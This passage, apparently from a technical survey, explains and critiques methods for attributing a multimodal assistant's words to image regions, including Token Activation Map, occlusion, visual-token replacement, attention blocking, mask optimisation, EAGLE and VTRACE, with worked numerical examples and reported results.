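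Some papers draw stronger conclusions from such maps. For example, *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes them as showing the "direct contribution" of visual tokens to a word, and treats a map for "car" that is dark everywhere as a sign that the word came from the language prior. Neither inference is safe without a test that changes the image.

### Token Activation Map

The best-known refinement of the lens is Token Activation Map (TAM), by Li and colleagues. In their opening example, Qwen2-VL-2B captioned a COCO photograph with a sentence that mentions a plate and later a fork, and the raw map for "fork" highlighted much of the plate. Li and colleagues call this interference from the context, meaning the prompt and the earlier words of the answer, and TAM subtracts an estimate of it.

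TAM first makes a last-layer map $A_k$ for every token of the prompt and the answer up to the target, keeping only positive scores. It then gives each earlier token $k$ a relevance $r_k$, which is the target word's score, again without negative values, at that token's text position. An earlier copy of the target word gets a relevance of 0, so that the word does not cancel itself. The estimated interference is the weighted average

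$$E = \sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sum_m r_m + \epsilon} A_k,$$

in which $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To decide how much of $E$ to remove from the target's map $A$, TAM picks the scale $s$ that makes $A - sE$ as small as possible in the least-squares sense. The software searches for $s$ numerically, but the solution has a simple form, $s = (A \cdot E)/(E \cdot E)$.

In this invented example, "plate" is the only earlier word that counts.

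| Patch | Raw score, "fork" | Raw score, "plate" | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 4 | 8 | −0.9 |
| Fork | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Bare table | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The scale is (4 × 8 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (64 + 4) ≈ 0.62. The plate was nearly as bright as the fork before the subtraction, and its value is negative afterwards.

The result still has isolated bright specks, which TAM reduces with a rank Gaussian filter. For each patch, the filter sorts the nine values in a 3 by 3 window and averages them with weights that are highest for the median and decrease towards both ends of the ranking. The more the nine values vary relative to their mean, the more evenly the filter spreads the weights. For a window with one value of 9 and eight zeros, a median filter would return 0, a plain average would return 1, and the rank Gaussian filter returns about 0.5 if its weights are rescaled to add up to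 1. Finally, TAM sets the remaining negative values to zero.

Li and colleagues tested the two components on captions that Qwen2-VL-2B generated for COCO photographs. Object overlap compares an object word's map with the object's outline. The function-word score is the share of the picture that stays dark for words such as "is" and "the". The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

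| Components | Object overlap | Function-word score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (CAM) | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| Filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| Both | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.1 |

Together the components add 8.96 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. But the subtraction alone barely improves the maps of objects and mostly darkens the maps of function words. The special filter matters less than filtering at all, since replacing it with an ordinary Gaussian filter gives a combined score of 38.16.

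The gains extend to other assistants. Across seven models from the LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families, TAM raised the combined score on COCO captions by 5.45 to 11.01 points, with an average of 8.01. Object overlap rose by an average of 4.98. These figures all measure plausibility, which Li and colleagues chose because they consider deletion tests invalid for generated text.

### Is the subtraction causal?

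Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", after the potential outcomes framework, which defines an effect as the difference between what happens with a treatment and what would have happened without it. Here the missing outcome is the map for "fork" without the earlier words, and TAM estimates the difference from the maps of those words. They chose not to intervene on the input because an assistant has too many input and output tokens to test them all, and because a changed input leads to a different answer that is hard to compare with the original. Fixed-answer scoring avoids the changed answer, but the number of tokens is still a problem.

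In these assistants, however, the missing outcome does not have to be estimated. Deleting every word after the image would not change the visual states or the raw map for "fork", so "plate" cannot have interfered with that map. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) attributes the interference to the state that produces the word, which depends on the earlier text, but the raw map is not computed from that state.

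A more likely explanation is that patches on the plate match the rows for both words, either because the rows are similar or because the patches carry information about table settings in general. Li and colleagues' statistics fit this explanation. More closely related words tended to have a smaller distance between their raw maps, with a correlation of −0.16 across random pairs of tokens and −0.36 among the most closely related pairs.

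Changing the word order shows the problem, because the refined map depends on that order even where the visual states don't. If the caption had been "a fork next to a plate", the raw map for "fork" would have been identical, but TAM would have had no earlier "plate" to subtract.

TAM's subtraction could also erase a real dependence. Suppose that in the cake photograph, which has no fork, only a glint on the rim of the plate led to the word "fork". If the scores for "fork" were 4 on the rim and 1 on the bare table, and the scores for "plate" were 8 and 0, the scale would be 0.5 and the rim would drop to 0. The bare table would keep its 1 and become the brightest part of the map, so an auditor would look there instead of at the rim.

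To check the causal claim, Li and colleagues ran what they call a placebo test, in which they replaced the target word's map with the map of a random earlier token. Object overlap fell to 6.2 per cent, which shows that the maps are specific to their words. But the result would be the same if the assistant had ignored the highlighted regions when it wrote the answer, so the test doesn't support the causal claim.

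### Several scales and a different context map

In *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the lens but change both the map's input and its output. They have since revised the method and renamed its two parts evidence recomposition and predictive context residualisation.

One visual token covers only a small square of the image, often just part of an object, so its state may suggest a word other than the target. In evidence recomposition, Liang and colleagues address this by running the assistant on copies of the image at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times its size. They make a map for the word from each copy, enlarge the maps to the same size and average them. At half size, a visual token covers four times as much of the scene. For models with a fixed input size, such as LLaVA-1.5, they paste each smaller copy onto a blank background. Averaging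 favours regions that are bright at every scale over specks that depend on where the grid falls.

Context residualisation uses a subtraction like TAM's, but with different weights. For each earlier position, it ranks the 50 words to which the assistant gave the highest probability of coming next, and compares this ranking with the one at the target's position. In the formula as first published, if the two rankings agree to degree $r$, the earlier token gets a weight of $1 - r$. The formula therefore subtracts unrelated words most, whereas TAM subtracts related words most. The revision keeps the ranked lists, the least-squares scale and TAM's filter.

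Liang and colleagues compared the variants on COCO captions by Qwen2-VL-2B, using the same filter throughout.

| Subtraction | Object overlap | Function-word score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| Plain average of earlier maps | 27.84 | 49.85 | 35.72 |
| TAM's weights | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| Ranked lists | 27.07 | 91.43 | 41.78 |
| Ranked lists, three scales | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |

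At a single scale, the plain average gives the best object overlap, so neither weighting scheme helped to find objects. Both earn their advantage on function words. The simplest reading is that raw maps share a common background, and that subtracting almost any mixture of other words' maps removes some of it. This would explain why two nearly opposite theories of interference both seem to work. (For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper prints the same three figures for TAM in one table and for the plain average in another, so the comparison is less certain there.)

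The full method had the highest combined score on all nine models and three datasets. On COCO captions, it beat TAM by 4.98 to 13.96 points. It took 1.93 seconds per picture on an A100 GPU, compared with 1.61 for TAM.

Liang and colleagues also ran the deletion and insertion tests that Li and colleagues had ruled out, holding the answer fixed. When they removed the 30 per cent of the picture that each map ranked highest, the log-probability of object words from Qwen2-VL-2B fell by 1.96 for CAM, 2.18 for TAM and 2.40 for the new method, which makes a word about 11 times less likely. The differences were larger for InternVL2.5-8B, where removing CAM's top 10 per cent lowered the log-probability by only 0.12 and removing TAM's lowered it by 1.07. So for objects that are in the picture, the answer often depends on the regions where the word is readable, and subtraction and filtering help to find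 those regions.

The test covered only words that matched an annotated object, so it excluded a hallucinated "fork". The subtraction also kept only 42.28 per cent of the evidence that the maps showed within the outlines of objects. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove useful evidence when the target shares image regions with an earlier word, as "fork" does with "plate". With either method, it helps to keep the unsubtracted map for a disputed word and compare it with maps for a few words the assistant did not write, such as "spoon". These extra maps take almost no extra computation because the visual states are already available. If the map for "spoon" highlights the same stretch of rim, the lens has picked up something that suggests cutlery in general.

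## Removing image regions or visual tokens and measuring the change

Even if the word "fork" can be decoded from the image region showing the rim of the plate, the assistant may not have used that information in its answer. One can test this by removing the rim, feeding the original answer back in, and checking whether "fork" becomes less probable. One can remove the pixels before they reach the encoder, remove the visual tokens after the connector, or block attention between the text and those tokens. The results can differ for the same region because information spreads as it moves through the assistant, and a late intervention leaves copies made earlier intact.

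| What one changes | Copies of the evidence that survive | What a fall in the target score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None, if the filling hides the region | The answer depended on that part of the picture |
| Visual tokens | Those the encoder put into other visual tokens | The language model used the content of those tokens |
| Attention from text to visual tokens | The encoder's copies, and any that other visual tokens pick up inside the language model | The text positions took information directly from those tokens |

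### Covering pixels

The simplest version, occlusion, covers one region of the photograph at a time and scores the fixed answer each time. A region's score is how much the target score falls when that region is covered. An 8 by 8 grid takes 64 forward passes, plus one for the intact photograph. In LLaVA-1.5, each square of this grid is 42 pixels wide and holds nine patches. Covering the 576 patches one at a time takes nine times as many passes and often reveals less, because the neighbouring patches usually show more of the same object.

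Whatever fills the removed region can itself affect the assistant's answer. A grey square adds four sharp edges, and noise adds a texture. Blur adds little, but it leaves more of the original content in place. A light blur would turn a bright line on the rim into a bright smear, and the probability of "fork" might not change. It helps to look at the blurred picture before trusting the result, and to repeat the test with a different filling.

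Xing and colleagues compared three baseline images for the masks they computed for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Baseline image | MMVP deletion | MMVP insertion | CV-Bench deletion | CV-Bench insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.402 | 0.965 |
| Blank | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.403 | 0.837 |
| Noise | 0.381 | 0.696 | 0.392 | 0.884 |

Blur did best except on CV-Bench deletion, where noise was slightly better. The large gaps are all in insertion, and they may reflect the test as much as the maps, because a few sharp regions still form a coherent scene on a blurred background but not on a black one.

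Inpainting fills the gap more naturally by using an image-editing model to paint over the object with plausible background, which avoids artificial edges. However, the result depends on the model's learned priors about what belongs there.

### Replacing visual tokens

Neo and colleagues tested how much of an object's information is in the visual tokens at its location. They selected 4,318 COCO photographs containing one small instance of an object that LLaVA-1.5 identified normally but not when noise covered it. This filter excludes objects that the model would have guessed from the scene, so the results apply to words like "cake" but not to a hallucinated "fork".

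They then replaced the object's visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose an average to keep the input close to what the language model normally receives, although averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. They asked for a description, asked whether the object was present, and asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 hand-picked photographs. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The token counts are averages for the first two tests.

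| Tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Highest by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

Neo and colleagues conclude that object information is highly localised, and removing an object's tokens did impair identification more than removing random tokens. But the fall of "over 70%" in their abstract occurred only when the surrounding tokens were removed too. When only the object's own tokens were removed, LLaVA still named the object in two-thirds of the descriptions, even though it could not identify the object in these same photographs when noise was added to the object's pixels.

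The likely reason is that the encoder mixes patches, which can put some information about the cake into the vector for a strip of table beside it. Replacing the cake's tokens after encoding leaves that information in place, whereas covering the cake's pixels prevents it from being copied. The noise itself could also account for some of the gap if it disturbed the encoding of the rest of the picture.

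The exact percentages may be unreliable. All of LLaVA-1.5's figures in the first two tests are whole multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that they come from about 40 photographs, not the full set.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which covered 2,248 objects and used inpainting for the filter. LLaVA-1.5-7B listed 58.1 per cent of the objects before any replacement, 19.4 per cent after the object's tokens were replaced, and 11.3 per cent after the ring of tokens around them was replaced too. Replacing the same number of random tokens left the figure at 56.6 per cent. The neighbouring tokens mattered less here, perhaps because the objects were larger (about 46 tokens on average) and a large object has less edge for its size. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced only the inside of each object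 and left its outermost ring of tokens, the model still listed 55.3 per cent. Small objects have few inner tokens to replace, but the result shows that a thin ring of tokens can preserve much of the information the model uses to list an object.

In both studies, removing the annotated object did more damage than removing a similar number of tokens chosen by integrated gradients. The tokens chosen by gradients may be scattered, leaving enough of their neighbours to compensate. Anyone testing a map by removing tokens should therefore also widen the removed area by one ring of tokens and compare the effect with that of removing an equally large area elsewhere.

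Token interventions can also show whether layout matters. Shuffling all the visual tokens slightly raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for listing objects, to 62.4 per cent, but lowered its score for drawing boxes around them from 35.3 to 1.9 per cent.

### Blocking attention

Blocking attention means setting the raw attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity in chosen layers. The softmax then gives those connections a weight of zero and raises the other weights in the row. The visual tokens stay in the sequence. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that, unlike deleting a visual token, blocking only the text from attending to it leaves other visual tokens with access to it. Its content can then reach the text through them.

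Neo and colleagues used this technique on their open questions, stopping the position that predicts the answer from attending to the object's tokens and the tokens immediately around them. Blocking layers 1 to 10 had no effect, while blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 0.82 of its original level. Blocking all layers reduced it to 0.67. On the same questions, replacing those tokens had made 86.7 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Most of the evidence must therefore have been able to reach the answer by another route, probably through the words of the question.

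*What's in the Image?* (2024) separately tested the route through the words of the request. When the generated words were blocked from attending to the image, the assistant could still get visual information through the request, and its F1 score was 0.4 out of 1. When the request was blocked instead, the assistant failed completely, even though the generated words could still attend to the image.

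Assistants differ in which layers matter most. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 62.0 per cent on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Blocking attention between text and image in layers 1 to 7 lowered accuracy to 61.5 per cent, compared with 51.7 per cent for layers 9 to 15 and 61.8 per cent for layers 27 to 32. In InternVL3.5, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the largest losses in middle to late layers, so a range chosen for LLaVA may miss the relevant layers in other assistants. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because an answer's probability can fall considerably before the answer changes. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) tracks the change in that probability instead.

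One can also reverse the experiment and restore a single component. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran an assistant on a photograph with the object painted out, then copied in one attention head's output from the run on the original. They measured how much of the difference in perplexity this closed:

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}.$$

If perplexity is 5 without the object, 1 with it and 4 after the copying, the head restores a quarter of the difference. On 50 images, this fraction was near zero for most heads in LLaVA, and the influential heads were mainly in layers 11 to 16. The method can help choose heads for an attention map by their effect on the answer, although it doesn't identify image regions itself.

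### Two slices of cake

Suppose the photograph shows two slices of cake instead of one. These are invented probabilities for the word "cake".

| What the assistant receives | Probability of "cake" |
|---|---|
| Both slices | 0.90 |
| Left slice covered | 0.88 |
| Right slice covered | 0.87 |
| Both slices covered | 0.05 |
| One slice kept, everything else blurred | 0.85 |

Occluding one region at a time gives the two slices of cake scores of only 0.02 and 0.03. The map is almost blank, which could be misread as evidence that "cake" came from the language prior. Restoring regions to a fully blurred picture shows that the slices do support the answer, since restoring either one raises the probability of "cake" from 0.03 to 0.85.

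A fairer score averages the effect of covering a slice while the other slice is visible and while the other is covered. For the left slice, the effects are 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and 0.87 − 0.05 = 0.82, which average 0.42. The right slice gets 0.43, and the two scores add up to the full drop of 0.85. These averages are Shapley values, which divide a total among regions by averaging each region's effect over every order in which the regions could appear. Calculating them exactly for $N$ regions requires scoring $2^N$ combinations, so in practice one has to sample the combinations.

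Real assistants can behave like this even with one object. InternVL3.5 receives a small version of the whole picture and several enlarged tiles. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that removing an object's tokens from the small version lowered the share of objects it listed by 9.5 points, removing them from the tiles lowered it by 6.6, and removing them from both lowered it by 50.1. They call this synergy rather than redundancy because the two views supply different details. Someone making a map still faces the same problem as with the slices, because each view largely compensates for the loss of the other.

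The keeping test fails in the opposite case, when two regions matter only together. Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.62 when a glint on the rim and a shadow beside it are both visible, but 0.55 if either or both are covered. Covering either region reveals its role, but keeping only one shows no effect. A thorough test should therefore both remove regions and keep them on their own.

*Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) gives the language model only one visual token and examines the probability of the model's top word. This shows what information the token carries on its own, but a one-token image is very different from the model's normal input.

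### Optimising a mask

The number of possible combinations makes an exhaustive search hopeless. Xing and colleagues instead adjust every part of a mask at once by following gradients, in an adaptation of iGOS++, a method for image classifiers. The mask $M$ has values between 0 and 1 and blends the photograph $I$ with the baseline image $\tilde I$:

$$\Phi(M) = I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1-M).$$

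A value of 1 leaves an area sharp and a value of 0 blurs it. The method looks for the mask that minimises

$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(H)) + a\,\|H\|_1 + b\,e^{-\gamma t}\,\|H\|_2 + c\,\text{BTV}(M),$$

where $H = 1-M$, $f$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the selected answer tokens, and $t$ counts the steps. The first term favours blurring areas that the answer needs, and the second favours areas that are enough to produce it when only they are sharp. The important areas are those where $M$ is close to 0, so $H$ is the map to display.

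Here are the first two terms for the two slices, with "cake" as the only selected word and assuming a probability of 0.89 when only the two slices are sharp.

| Areas with $M = 0$ | $f$, those areas blurred | $f$, only those areas sharp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −3.51 | 3.40 |
| One slice | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Both slices | −3.00 | −0.12 | −2.88 |

The starting value, 3.40, is the log-likelihood ratio of "cake". Selecting the first slice lowers the objective by 3.37, almost entirely because that slice is sufficient, so a mask that only had to be sufficient could include just that slice. Selecting the second lowers the objective by another 2.91, because only blurring both slices removes the evidence.

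The other terms control the mask's shape. The term with weight $a$ penalises the total amount of blurring, which keeps the map sparse. Bilateral total variation (BTV) penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, but less where the photograph has an edge. Without a smoothness term, the search could find scattered specks that disrupt the encoder without hiding any evidence. Xing and colleagues set $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 1, 0.1 and 10.

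The term with weight $b$ helps with local optima, which are masks that any small change makes worse even though a much better mask exists. It adds a bowl-shaped penalty that fades after the start, a technique called graduated non-convexity. At a decay rate of 0.2 per step, the penalty falls to 14 per cent of its initial strength after ten steps.

The original iGOS++ optimises separate masks for deletion and insertion and multiplies them. Using one mask for both cut the average time per sample from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds, but the separate masks scored slightly better in five of six comparisons. On MMStar, for example, their deletion score was 0.279, against 0.292 for the single mask (lower is better). Using one mask makes sense for a thousand images, but the 12 seconds it saves hardly matter for one disputed answer.

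The table compares the single mask with three other methods on MMVP. Iterated integrated attributions is a transformer method that combines gradients from interpolated inputs and internal states.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B deletion | LLaVA-1.5-7B insertion | LLaVA-OneVision-7B deletion | LLaVA-OneVision-7B insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| Chefer's rule | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
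| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| Optimised mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

The mask scores best in every column, though this result is partly circular because the mask is optimised for nearly the same quantities that the test measures. In insertion, its lead over the best transformer method is only 0.006 for LLaVA-1.5 but much larger for LLaVA-OneVision, which processes a picture at several resolutions. A mask over pixels does not depend on how the encoder arranges its features, so it also works for Cambrian, which uses a mixture of encoders that neither transformer method can handle.

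Xing and colleagues also used the masks to compare assistants. Changing the vision encoder significantly affected the results ($p = 0.0008$), while the effect of changing the language model's size was not significant ($p = 0.121$).

### Searching over regions with EAGLE

Mask optimisation needs gradients all the way back to the pixels. EAGLE, which Chen and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, needs only forward passes. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are compact areas of similar colour that tend to follow the edges of objects. For a set $S$ of these regions, taken from the full set $V$, it computes

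$$F(S) = \sum_i p(y_i \mid S) + \sum_i \big(1 - p(y_i \mid V \setminus S)\big),$$

where the sums run over the chosen answer tokens and the preceding words stay fixed. The first sum measures sufficiency, the probability of the tokens when only $S$ is visible. The second measures necessity, how improbable they become when $S$ is missing.

The search starts with no regions selected. It tries each one, keeps the one that raises $F$ most, and repeats this with the remaining regions until it has ranked them all. For "cake", with each slice as one region, $F$ starts at 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13. Adding the right slice gives 0.85 + 0.13 = 0.98, just ahead of the left slice at 0.97. Both together give 0.89 + 0.95 = 1.84. EAGLE therefore ranks the right slice first, mainly because it raises the sufficiency term, and the left slice second, mainly because adding it raises the necessity term. If two regions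 work only in combination, the search can find the first of them through the necessity term.

Greedy search can still miss the best set. Chen and colleagues cite a guarantee that the set it finds scores at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ times as high as the best one, where $\gamma$ is 1 if each region adds less as the set grows, and smaller if regions reinforce one another. This guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best score for $\gamma = 1$ and 39 per cent for $\gamma = 0.5$.

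The ranking is more reliable than the colours on the map. As printed, the formula gives the top region, the right slice, a score of 0. Each later region gets the previous region's score minus the size of its own gain. The left slice comes second and raises $F$ by 0.86, so it scores −0.86. The remaining regions together can add only 0.03, so the lowest score is about −0.89. After the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the right slice has 1 and the left slice has 0.03, which makes the left slice nearly as dark as the table. Plotting the order of selection or the gains themselves avoids this problem.

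The table shows EAGLE's results for whole answers, with the better of LLaVA-CAM and the optimised mask in brackets.

| Task and assistant | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.597 (0.530) | 0.455 (0.517) |
| COCO captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.701 (0.561) | 0.460 (0.507) |
| COCO captions, InternVL3.5-4B | 0.767 (0.627) | 0.465 (0.573) |
| MMVP questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.796 (0.776) | 0.747 (0.770) |
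| MMVP questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.782 (0.751) | 0.700 (0.721) |
| MMVP questions, InternVL3.5-4B | 0.801 (0.735) | 0.678 (0.716) |

EAGLE leads throughout, but by much less on questions than on captions. The paper's introduction gives average gains of 20.6 per cent in insertion and 8.1 per cent in deletion for question answering, which match the results for sensitive tokens on these three assistants. For whole answers, the average gains are about 5 and 4 per cent. Many words in these answers stay probable however the image is changed, so there is little for any map to explain.

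EAGLE's advantage is greater for single object words in captions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 0.640 for insertion and 0.205 for deletion, while the optimised mask scored 0.409 and 0.381. EAGLE's highest point fell inside the annotated box in 80.5 per cent of cases, compared with 66.2 per cent for the mask and 18.2 per cent for TAM.

Insertion and deletion closely resemble EAGLE's two terms, so these comparisons are also partly circular. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions, each term mainly improved the score it resembles. Sufficiency alone gave 0.698 for insertion and 0.525 for deletion, necessity alone gave 0.618 and 0.461, and both together gave 0.701 and 0.460.

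EAGLE uses little memory. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it used 17.7 gigabytes, compared with 47.2 for LLaVA-CAM and 96.9 for mask optimisation. Seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so EAGLE needs little more than the model itself. The gap varies with the task. On MMVP, mask optimisation used only 32.8 gigabytes for the same assistant.

EAGLE's search requires many model runs. It evaluates $N$ candidates, then $N-1$, and so on, for a total of $N(N+1)/2$, or 2,080 with 64 regions. Each candidate needs one run with its regions kept and another with them removed, for a total of 4,160 runs. At an assumed 20 runs per second, one map takes about three and a half minutes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits EAGLE's use at scale. Using 36 regions reduces the candidates to 666 and lowers the caption insertion score only from 0.701 to 0.687, with almost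 no change in the deletion score.

*PhaseWin* (2026) reports a faster search that took about 1,400 forward passes on COCO captions, while greedy search took an average of 2,932 or 4,169, depending on the setting. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), PhaseWin still falls short of greedy search, mainly in a minority of cases that are sensitive to how it partitions the regions.

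### When the interface hides the weights

Someone who can only upload pictures and read replies cannot replace visual tokens, block attention or compute gradients. They can still cover a region of the image or keep only that region, but what they can measure depends on whether the interface reports log-probabilities.

Some interfaces report probabilities only for words the model has just generated. Scoring a fixed answer then requires supplying its beginning, such as "a slice of cake on a white plate next to a", and reading the probability of the next word. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem because the decisive word comes first. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* says that this kind of search can be applied directly when the target is the probability of the answer's first token. If the interface lists only the most likely words, only an upper limit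 is known for the probability of a word that drops off the list.

Without log-probabilities, one can generate many answers for each version of the picture and count how often "fork" appears. Ten answers per version are usually enough to distinguish rates of 0.90 and 0.05. For rates of 0.62 and 0.55, the difference reaches twice its standard error only with about 400 answers per version. An 8 by 8 occlusion map would then require more than 25,000 answers. One can use fewer answers by first covering and keeping each half of the picture, then subdividing only the halves that affect the rate.

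Because the assistant writes a new answer each time, the count includes the image's indirect influence through earlier words such as "cake", which fixed-answer scoring leaves out. A provider may update the model during the test, so it is safer to mix requests with the original picture among the altered ones than to run all the originals first.

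## Following image evidence through written reasoning

Many newer assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes over thousands of tokens. Suppose a user gives such an assistant the cake photograph and asks which dessert is on the plate: (A) pie, (B) cake or (C) ice cream. The assistant writes that the slice has layers and frosting, concludes that it is cake, and ends with "Final answer: B". Blurring the photograph while keeping these words fixed hardly changes the probability of "B", because the text already contains "cake". The image determined the answer earlier, while the assistant was writing its reasoning.

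The log-likelihood ratio of "B" is therefore close to 0, as it would be for a guess based on the language prior. To tell an answer based on the image from such a guess, one has to follow the evidence back through the reasoning.

### Adding up the routes

In an invented example, the image contributes 0.5 to the reasoning word "cake", "cake" contributes 0.4 to the answer "B", and the image contributes 0.05 to "B" directly. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives the image a total contribution of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.25. A map of the direct contribution alone would miss 80 per cent of this total.

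Studies of attention show that the direct link between the image and the model's text weakens as the reasoning proceeds. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that attention to the image gradually falls, and *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that it eventually becomes negligible. Both papers call this visual forgetting, and *Remember-R1* (2026) links it to reasoning that departs from the facts in the picture.

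But attention to the image would also fall if the assistant had already written down what it needed. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) summarises work in which intermediate "visual thoughts" carry image information to deeper layers of reasoning. Still, written reasoning seems to lose some useful evidence. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, showing the image again at regular intervals beat ordinary reasoning by around 1.5 per cent.

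### How VTRACE measures a link

*Tracing the Evidence* introduced the VTRACE method in September 2026. VTRACE starts from the attention weights and value vectors of one forward pass over the image, the question and the fixed response. It assigns a number to every link and then sums over all the routes.

Let $f_i$ be the vector that a head would pass on from token $i$ at an attention weight of 1. From each image token's vector, VTRACE subtracts the average over all image tokens, and it does the same for the tokens of the prompt. The result, $\tilde f_i$, contains only what distinguishes the token from others of its kind. The link from token $i$ to a later token $j$ is

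$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\Big[ \sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)} \, \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)} \cdot \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \Big]^{+}}{\big\| \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \big\|},$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention that $j$ pays to $i$, and $\Delta_j$ is everything that attention adds to position $j$ in that layer. A link is strong if $j$ attends to $i$ and the vector from $i$ points the same way as the total update.

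Suppose two patches pass on the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) with equal attention, and the update points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Without subtracting their average, the patches score 2.6 and 1.0. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), removes the large component they share and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which score 0.8 and −0.8. VTRACE then sets the negative score to zero.

This formula contains no logit, so a VTRACE map, like an attention map, cannot show what favoured "cake" over "pie". As printed, the formula also uses the position where a word is already the input, rather than the one that predicts it. The code may use a different position, so it is worth checking before using the method to explain a one-token answer.

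### Summing every path

VTRACE divides all the links by the largest one to obtain $\hat W$, and adds up the paths of every length:

$$R = \gamma \hat W + \gamma^2 \hat W^2 + \gamma^3 \hat W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - I.$$

The entries of $\hat W^2$ are sums over all paths with two links, those of $\hat W^3$ over all paths with three, and so on. Because every link runs from an earlier token to a later one, no path can loop, and the series is finite. With 300 reasoning tokens between a patch and the answer, there are $2^{300}$ possible paths, and one matrix inverse sums over all of them. The factor $\gamma$ can make longer paths count for less, but VTRACE uses $\gamma = 1$, which gave the best results.

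Without the division, the three links above give $\hat W^2$ a single entry, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the image's total in $R$ is 0.25, five times the direct link. Dividing by 0.5 changes the links to 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the total to 0.9, nine times the direct link. A path's weight depends on how one scales the links, so the totals are better for ranking tokens than for stating how much of an answer came from the image.

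VTRACE scores a token by multiplying its total contribution to the chosen answer tokens by the sum of 1 and everything that reaches it from earlier tokens. In the unscaled case, "cake" scores (1 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.

The paper's main example is a photograph of an officer whose cap is important evidence for the answer. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, and following only the strongest path raised it to 51st. Summing all paths raised it to 2nd, because the cap's influence had spread over many reasoning words, including "wearing" and "badge".

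The appendix gives averages for the same effect. When only direct links were counted, 58 per cent of a generated token's credit went to the 20 tokens just before it. When all paths were counted, 75 per cent went to tokens further back. The image's share of the answer's credit rose from 0.7 per cent with direct links alone to 1.6 per cent with paths of up to two links, 6.2 per cent with up to eight, and 8.5 per cent with all paths.

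Summing so many paths could also make the maps of different words look alike, as happens in attention rollout. Comparing the answer's map with the map of an unrelated nearby word is a quick way to check for this.

### Putting image and text on one scale

Ranking image patches and question words together requires comparable scores, but the raw scores favour text. In one example, an assistant correctly counted two dogs, but two older methods included no image patches in their ten top-ranked tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters, punctuation and question words.

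VTRACE corrects this with three more forward passes. It replaces the image tokens, the question tokens, or both with padding and measures how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls. It then splits the joint loss between image and text with Shapley values, the same averaging that gave the two slices of cake their fair shares. If $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ are the three losses, the image's part is

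$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\big).$$

Suppose padding the image causes a drop of 6, padding the question causes a drop of 10, and padding both causes a drop of 20. The image's share of the combined drop is (6 + 20 − 10) / 2 = 8 and the text's is 12, so the image should hold 40 per cent of the total score. If the raw scores add up to 2 for the image and 18 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 6, which raises the image total to 12 and leaves the text total at 18.

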